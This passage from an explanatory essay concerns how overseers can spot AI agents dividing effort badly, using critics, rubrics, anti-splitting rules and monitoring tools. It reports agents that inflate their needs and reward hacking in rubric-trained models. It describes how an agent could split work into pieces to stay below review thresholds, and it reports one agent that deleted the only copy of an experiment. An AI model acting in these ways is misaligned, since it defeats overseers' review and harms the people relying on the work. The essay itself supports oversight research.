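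|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 90 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features | 40 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Safety testing | 10 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The overseer has to divide each answer by the hours involved before comparing them, because 10% is nine hours for polish but only one for testing. Testing then comes out far ahead, whereas the undivided answers put features first and polish and safety testing level. Moving nine hours from polish to testing raises the total by 3.1, to 34.7.

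This method is useful because nobody has to understand the whole task, but the parts may overstate their needs. A department usually wants a bigger budget, and an agent trained to do well on its own piece may overrate what more time on it would achieve.

Inflated reports do less damage than one might expect when the allocation is very bad. If every report is inflated by the same factor, the comparison doesn't change. The report for polish would have to be inflated about nine times as much as the one for safety testing to hide the problem here. Suppose an overseer leaves features alone and moves hours from polish to testing only while the reported value per hour of testing is more than twice that of polish. If the reports are accurate, this ends at about 31/40/69, which is worth 43.2. That allocation recovers nine tenths of the loss, even though the overseer's rule allows for a good deal of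 dishonesty.

The overseer can also ask for specifics about how extra hours would be used. "We would test the doses for patients under ten kilos" is a better answer than "we would be more thorough", partly because the overseer can grant the hours and check whether the testing happens.

An overseer who considers only small changes will miss a large opportunity that can't be divided, such as the infant-dosing feature with its tests. The question also covers only parts that exist, so if nobody is responsible for training the nurses who will use the software, nobody will ask for more time to do it.

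### A critic with a counterproposal

A critic can look for both kinds of omission. The overseer asks another person or AI system to propose a better division of the same total. This uses the asymmetry directly, because the critic has to find only one better division.

The critic should have to say where the hours would come from, because nearly every project would benefit from more safety testing if time were unlimited. For example, the critic could propose moving thirty hours from polish to safety testing, which would raise the value of the software from 31.6 to 39.4. To assess that proposal, the overseer doesn't have to judge all 140 hours, only whether thirty more hours of testing would have been worth more to the hospital than the last thirty hours of polish.

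In this example the critic's job is easy, because 6,016 of the 6,215 alternatives, or 97%, are better than 90/40/10. A critic who proposed divisions at random would nearly always find an improvement. There are fewer improvements closer to the best division, and none at 10/40/90.

How much the overseer can conclude when the critic finds nothing depends on how often the critic finds an improvement when there is one. Finding nothing is good evidence that the allocation is decent if that rate is nine in ten, but very weak evidence if it is one in ten. The overseer can estimate the rate by giving the critic some deliberately spoiled plans and counting how many it catches.

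Some counterproposals don't require the hospital's weights, such as moving money from the dose calculation to the patient records to prevent more injuries at the same cost. A critic should look for these first, because the agent can't defend the original plan by appealing to different priorities.

A fair comparison of allocations uses only the evidence that the agent had when it divided the time. If fifty hours of testing turn up no faults, a critic can say in hindsight that the hospital wasted them, but nobody knew that beforehand. A critic that is rewarded whenever the overseer accepts a proposal may also learn to make persuasive proposals instead of good ones. Letting the agent reply would help, but the overseer would then have to judge an argument between two systems that may both know more about the software than the overseer does.

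### Judging the whole as well as the checklist

A person who uses the finished software may notice that something is out of proportion without knowing how the time was spent. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared this kind of judgment with automatic tests on the same work. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR then read 15 of its submissions and found none that the projects could have used without changes.

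Four of those 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one got the core functionality wrong despite passing. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix such a submission, about a third of the time the whole task had taken, but it describes these estimates as very rough.

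METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger and fairer comparison. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency among reviewers. That allowance was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, which suggests that judgments of a whole change are noisy too.

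Both comparisons only suggest misprioritization, because METR did not record how the agents divided their effort or hold them to a shared total. Some rejected changes were also wrong.

Research on *rubrics* comes closer. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and a judge, usually another AI model, marks each one as met or not. The score is normally the weighted share of criteria met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can then make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Suppose a rubric for the report on the dosing software gives 3 points for warning that nobody tested the infant doses and 1 point for each of nine simpler items. A report with all nine items but no warning scores 75%, while one with the warning and five items scores 67%.

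When developers train a model on such scores, it can learn to make this exchange. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions and compared its answers with those of the original. Three leading models judged the answers. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out.

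A reader's limited attention is shared among all the points, and the trained model added more points at the expense of accurate and relevant ones. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a similar shift within the rubric. As the total score rose in training, the scores on some dimensions of quality systematically fell, and the model came to favour dimensions that many criteria covered. This comes close to measuring allocation because it shows one kind of quality growing while another shrinks, but it doesn't show that the model had to give up one to get the other.

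Law offers a cruder example of a rubric missing what matters most. *SoK* (2026), a survey of automatic marking in law, describes a Polish study in which an AI judge had both the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. The AI judge gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had failed all three for cardinal errors, giving them 8 to 37 points.

Overseers should still keep the checklist. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested AI judges on correct and flawed reports. When the judges gave only an overall verdict, they passed every correct report, but three Claude models also passed between 75% and 100% of the reports that had missed a finding. Nobody had asked them to check for completeness. With six hand-written checks, the judges caught every flaw, whether they went through the checks as a list or read them as a single paragraph. What the judges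 looked for mattered more than whether they judged piece by piece. An overseer who wants a view on priorities should therefore ask for it directly, for example with a question about which part of the work deserved more time and which deserved less.

Comparing two finished versions may be easier than judging one. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed legal documents that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. When lawyers chose the better of two documents, they agreed with the intended order 67% of the time. Rubric scores agreed with it 54% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Comparisons took a median of 1.9 minutes, while rubrics took 4.7. When the researchers pooled many judgments on each task, the average rank correlation was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics.

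But the better documents also tended to be longer, and about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Some of that may be legitimate, since careful legal work often takes more words. The link with length is still a concern for anyone judging a report that spends eighteen pages on the interface.

Comparing versions is a good way to find a bad allocation, because the overseer sees what a different division would have produced. But someone has to spend hours producing the other version. If the hospital split its 140 hours between two versions, the better one could be worth at most 31.3, which is less than the badly divided original. Comparing two plans, or two small prototypes, would take much less work, but the hospital would learn less from it.

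### Rules against splitting

Reviewers don't have time to look at every whole project, so organisations usually set a threshold and review only what exceeds it. This gives people a reason to divide a project into pieces below the threshold. Suppose the hospital reviews any change to the software that takes more than ten hours. An agent can then spend 90 hours on polish without review by splitting the work into ten nine-hour changes.

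Environmental law has dealt with this for decades. In the European Union, authorities must assess projects that are likely to have significant effects on the environment before approving them. *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), a judgment of the European Court of Justice, concerned the rebuilding of almost all of Madrid's urban ring road. The regional rules required an assessment for work on any section longer than five kilometres. The city had split the scheme into 15 sub-projects, only one of which was longer than that, although by some estimates the whole scheme would increase traffic by nearly 25%.

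Madrid said that it had never meant to avoid the law, but the court's ruling did not depend on intent. The court held that developers can't get round the directive's purpose by splitting projects, and that a set of projects must not all escape assessment if their combined effects are likely to be significant. It later applied the principle to a power line that crossed a border. According to the summary on InforMEA, a database of environmental law, a country must assess a line of more than 15 kilometres even if less than 15 kilometres of the line lies within its borders.

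*Cumulative-effects review* goes further and considers a project together with other people's projects. One new well may hardly affect a river, but fifty wells would drain it. In the United States, federal rules from 1978 required agencies to count the effects of actions that are "individually minor but collectively significant".

American review became narrower in 2025. The White House council that had issued those rules withdrew them early in the year. In May the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. The Court held that the agency approving the railway did not have to study the oil wells and refineries it might encourage, since these were separate projects, and told judges to defer to agencies about where to set such limits. The ruling reduces how far an agency has to look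 beyond the project in front of it, though it does not permit a developer to cut one project into fifteen.

A review that follows every consequence may never end, which is a reason to limit its scope. The impact statement for the railway already ran to more than 3,600 pages. For AI agents, a rule against splitting would add up all the changes that serve the same purpose within, say, a month, and compare the total with the threshold. Somebody would then have to decide which changes serve the same purpose, and an agent could describe its polishing in many different ways.

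Such a rule makes sure that somebody looks at the total, preferably in time to change it, but it doesn't find a bad allocation by itself. The campaign group Transport & Environment observed in *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment* that the Madrid ruling was of little use to the people who had brought the case, because the road was almost complete by then.

### Tools for reviewing long runs

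All five methods assume that the overseer can find out what the agent did. A long run may leave a record that nobody has time to read. Several groups worked on this problem in 2026.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test called AgentMonBench for AI monitors, systems that read an agent's work and tell the user which decisions to check. It has three sets of 100 software examples:

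- In the first, the researchers deleted several requirements from the task description, and the monitor has to spot the choices in the code that the description no longer settles.
- In the second, they changed five documented behaviours in ways that the existing tests do not detect, and the monitor has to find them.
- The third uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision.

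On the real sessions, none of the eight monitors scored above 0.52 out of 1 for identifying the right decision. Long records made the evidence harder to find. Three of the monitors cited a correct piece of evidence in 67% of sessions for the shortest third of the records, but in 42% for the longest third. When Sun and colleagues grouped the evidence by what the agent was doing at the time, the 42% figure rose by about 11 percentage points.

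They then attached their tool to a working coding agent in five research tasks, two of which bear on allocation. In one, the plan included two measures of success but did not specify which had priority. The monitor flagged the omission, and the user chose the priority. In the other, a new method beat an old one, but the two had unequal search budgets. The monitor found this in the records and warned that the improvement might not be due to the method. This ledger check worked, but five selected cases cannot show how often such checks would work.

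The scored part of AgentMonBench covers single decisions, so it does not measure allocation. The researchers kept a real session only if they found no second decision that deserved the user's attention. The design would not cover an agent that drifts into 90 hours of polishing through a hundred small choices, none of them worth mentioning.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software, computer use and science. They found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible, and some were in runs that counted as successes. In one run that passed, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. Disk space was a shared resource, and the agent freed some of it without checking what the contents were worth.

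They also tested whether six leading models could find the first mistake in a failed run. The best results were 26.8% for software and 32.3% for computer use. A much smaller model they trained for this did better, and using it to choose among an agent's attempts raised the success rate on one set of computer tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%.

This work does not measure allocation either. A step counts as a mistake only if it takes the task off every path that could still solve it, and an unnecessary hour of polish rarely does that. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point because the failure built up gradually. If badly divided effort caused some of the failures, they would probably be mostly in this group, but the test of locating mistakes excludes it.

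The gap seems to be general. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,547 papers on long agent tasks into six categories, from planning and memory to evaluation and safety. None of the six is about dividing effort, though some of the papers may well touch on it. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers learn less from a single pass or fail as tasks get longer, and that they usually respond by scoring more of the individual steps. Those scores will help an overseer find errors, but they only assess parts of the task unless someone adds up the resources the steps used and compares the result with what else those resources could have achieved.

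A direct test of overseers would be fairly easy to build from *R³-Bench*. Its contests include a fixed budget, a record of how the agent used it, and separate measurements of how much each problem gains from more effort. A monitor could read the record of one contest and propose a different division of the same budget. The measurements would then show how many more problems that division could be expected to solve.
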